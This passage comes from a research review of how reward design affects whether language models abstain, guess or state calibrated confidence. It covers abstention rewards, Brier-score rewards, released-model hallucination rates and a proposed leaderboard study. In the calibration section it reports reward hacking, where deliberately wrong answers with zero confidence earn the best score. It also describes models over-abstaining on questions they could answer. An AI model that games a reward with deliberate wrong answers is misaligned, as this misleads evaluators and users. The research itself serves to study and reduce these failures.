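Several methods try to prevent excessive abstention by adjusting the reward for abstaining to the question's difficulty. In Gao's method, an abstention earns a point if none of the sampled answers to that question is correct, and otherwise loses a point, as a wrong answer does. Llama trained this way, after an initial stage that partly used binary rewards, answered 42.7 percent of Natural Questions correctly and 16.7 percent incorrectly. Under the ternary reward, it would score 26.0 points per 100 questions, compared with 23.4 for the model trained on that reward, which suggests that the ternary-trained model abstained more often than was best under its own reward.

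Gao's method works partly by lowering the threshold. Suppose a model attempts the same question eight times, each time with probability p of being right. Replacing one attempt with an abstention is beneficial only if p is below (1 − p)⁷, the probability that the other seven are all wrong. The break-even point is therefore about 20 percent instead of 50.

Zhang's method raises the reward for refusing questions that the model usually gets wrong, and adjusts that reward during training if the model refuses too often or too rarely. It produced about as many errors as a fixed reward of 0.2 (27.9 against 27.3 percent) but 4 percentage points more correct answers. Pan and colleagues use a similar adjustment that keeps the threshold at 50 percent. Their method beat the fixed ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, about as many as expected if the two methods were equally good. Each method was trained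 only once.

### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach is to make the model answer every question and reward it for stating its confidence accurately. A developer can then withhold answers below any chosen level of confidence without retraining the model.

The Brier score, which penalises inaccurate confidence, has a serious flaw when it is the only reward. A model can get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

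Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B with several rewards. The table shows three of the model's accuracy scores on HotpotQA-Modified, a set of questions with source texts. The researchers removed some of these texts to make the questions harder. The symbol c stands for the stated confidence.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
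| Brier score only | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier score | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

Combining correctness with the Brier score, a method that Tan and colleagues credit to Damani and others, kept accuracy almost unchanged. If the model states its true chance p of being right, its average reward is

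$$p - p(1-p)^2 - (1-p)\,p^2 = p^2$$

With the Brier score at its original weight, the average reward always increases with p, the probability that the answer is correct, so the model gains nothing by giving a worse answer. Doubling that weight changes the average to 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50 percent. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence then earns more than an honest attempt. Accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the harder questions, as this calculation predicts.

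The combined reward is closely related to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose a test draws its confidence threshold t at random from the density 2(1 − t), which favors low thresholds, and a model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above t. The model's average score then equals the combined reward. Training on stated confidence therefore amounts to training for every threshold at once.

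Models rewarded only for correctness were generally the most overconfident. On one set of maths problems, the model trained with the combined reward was well calibrated. These results support the prediction that binary rewards cause overconfidence, although some of the other rewards Tan and colleagues tried made models underconfident.

Che and colleagues recommend a similar reward with more weight on correctness, because it avoids the collapse. On the same mixture of questions that had led Qwen2.5-1.5B to stop answering, the share of questions answered after applying a confidence threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent, and accuracy rose from 43 to 69 percent. They measured the model's confidence from its internal activity, so they didn't test whether it could state that confidence in words.

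### Abstention in released models

In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini, mainly because it abstained far more often. If a correct answer earned one point, an error lost one and an abstention earned zero, o4-mini would score −51 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini −4, slightly worse than the zero a model would get by never answering.

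The comparison doesn't show that a change in reward caused the difference. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, so the two are different generations rather than two versions of one model. In OpenAI's post, Kalai and colleagues write that "evaluations themselves do not directly cause hallucinations", but argue that accuracy scores encourage developers to build models that guess.

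The AA-Omniscience benchmark already subtracts a point for each wrong answer. According to Che and colleagues, at least 33 of the more than 36 models in its 2025 results scored below zero. Released models still differ widely in how often they guess. The website Live in the Future lists 2026 hallucination rates on this benchmark (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly) of 86 percent for GPT-5.5, 50 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Gemini 4 Argon's rate is 4 percent, but on a later version of the benchmark.

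The developers of these models all compete on much the same accuracy-based leaderboards, so the leaderboards alone can't explain why one model guesses on most of the questions it doesn't answer correctly and another guesses on very few. The leaderboards could still make all the models guess more than they otherwise would.

A penalty for wrong answers also doesn't guarantee that scores improve through abstention. GPT-5.5 answered 57 percent of the questions correctly, which implies wrong answers on about 37 percent and a score of about 20. By the same calculation, GPT-5 scored about −10 in 2025. The improvement came from more correct answers, since among questions not answered correctly, the share with wrong answers instead of abstentions rose from 81 to 86 percent. The comparison is approximate because the two results used different reasoning settings and may come from different versions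 of the test.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

In their *Nature* experiment with four frontier models, Kalai and colleagues also tested whether models adjust to scoring rules stated in the prompt. They added a line to each SimpleQA question saying that abstaining would earn 0, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the credit for a correct answer. These levels are equivalent to penalties of zero, one, three and nine points for an error. The models abstained more as this credit rose.

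The models remained overconfident, however. Their scores were negative at the two highest penalties, which means that fewer than 75 percent of their answers were correct at the lower of the two and fewer than 90 percent at the higher.

Telling a cautious model how its answers will be scored can also make it guess. GPT-5-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini when the prompt didn't mention scoring, but more accurate when the prompt described it. Without that description, GPT-5-mini must therefore abstain on some questions it could answer correctly, as in Chen's experiment.

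Vaguer instructions have less consistent effects. Jha and colleagues told their two models to answer medical questions only if certain. Each model abstained on about 7 percent of the questions, although Granite got nearly half of them wrong. In Gao's study, Qwen abstained five times as often as Llama when the prompt allowed abstention.

### Testing whether leaderboards cause guessing

The training experiments provide good evidence that rewards change how often small models guess, but they don't show that leaderboards made commercial models guess. In the experiments, the score was the training reward, while a leaderboard influences a commercial model mainly through its developers' decisions. Supervised fine-tuning and human preferences could also have caused commercial models to guess.

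The experiments also give a reason to doubt that regrading would easily fix hallucination. A developer who responded by adding the new penalty to the training reward could lose a lot of accuracy or end up with a model that rarely answers. Using the penalty only to choose between finished models would avoid that risk, but it would help only if some of those models were already more cautious than others.

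A controlled study would have to vary the leaderboard and leave developers free to respond:

1. Give twenty teams the same base model, the same computing budget and the same collection of training data, including examples with abstentions.
2. Randomly assign ten teams to a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, and ten to one that states and applies penalties for errors.
3. Let each team choose its own training methods and submit the model that ranks highest on its leaderboard.
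4. Test the submitted models on new questions that don't mention a penalty. Count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, then ask the same questions again with an instruction to guess.

If the teams ranked by accuracy submitted models that gave more wrong answers and abstained less than the other teams' models, that would show that leaderboard grading caused guessing. If the models were similarly accurate in the final round, where every model has to guess, that would rule out a difference in knowledge. If the models differed only when a prompt stated a penalty, the change in grading would have taught them to recognise the test, with little benefit to ordinary users.

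A company could run a test without training new models by using the candidates it had already trained before a release. It would rank them once by accuracy and once with a penalty for errors, then compare the two winners' error rates on ordinary questions. If the same model won both times, the penalty would not have changed that release unless it had also changed how the company trained the candidates. If a more cautious model won under the penalty, the difference in error rates would show how much the company's choice of score had added to hallucination in that release.
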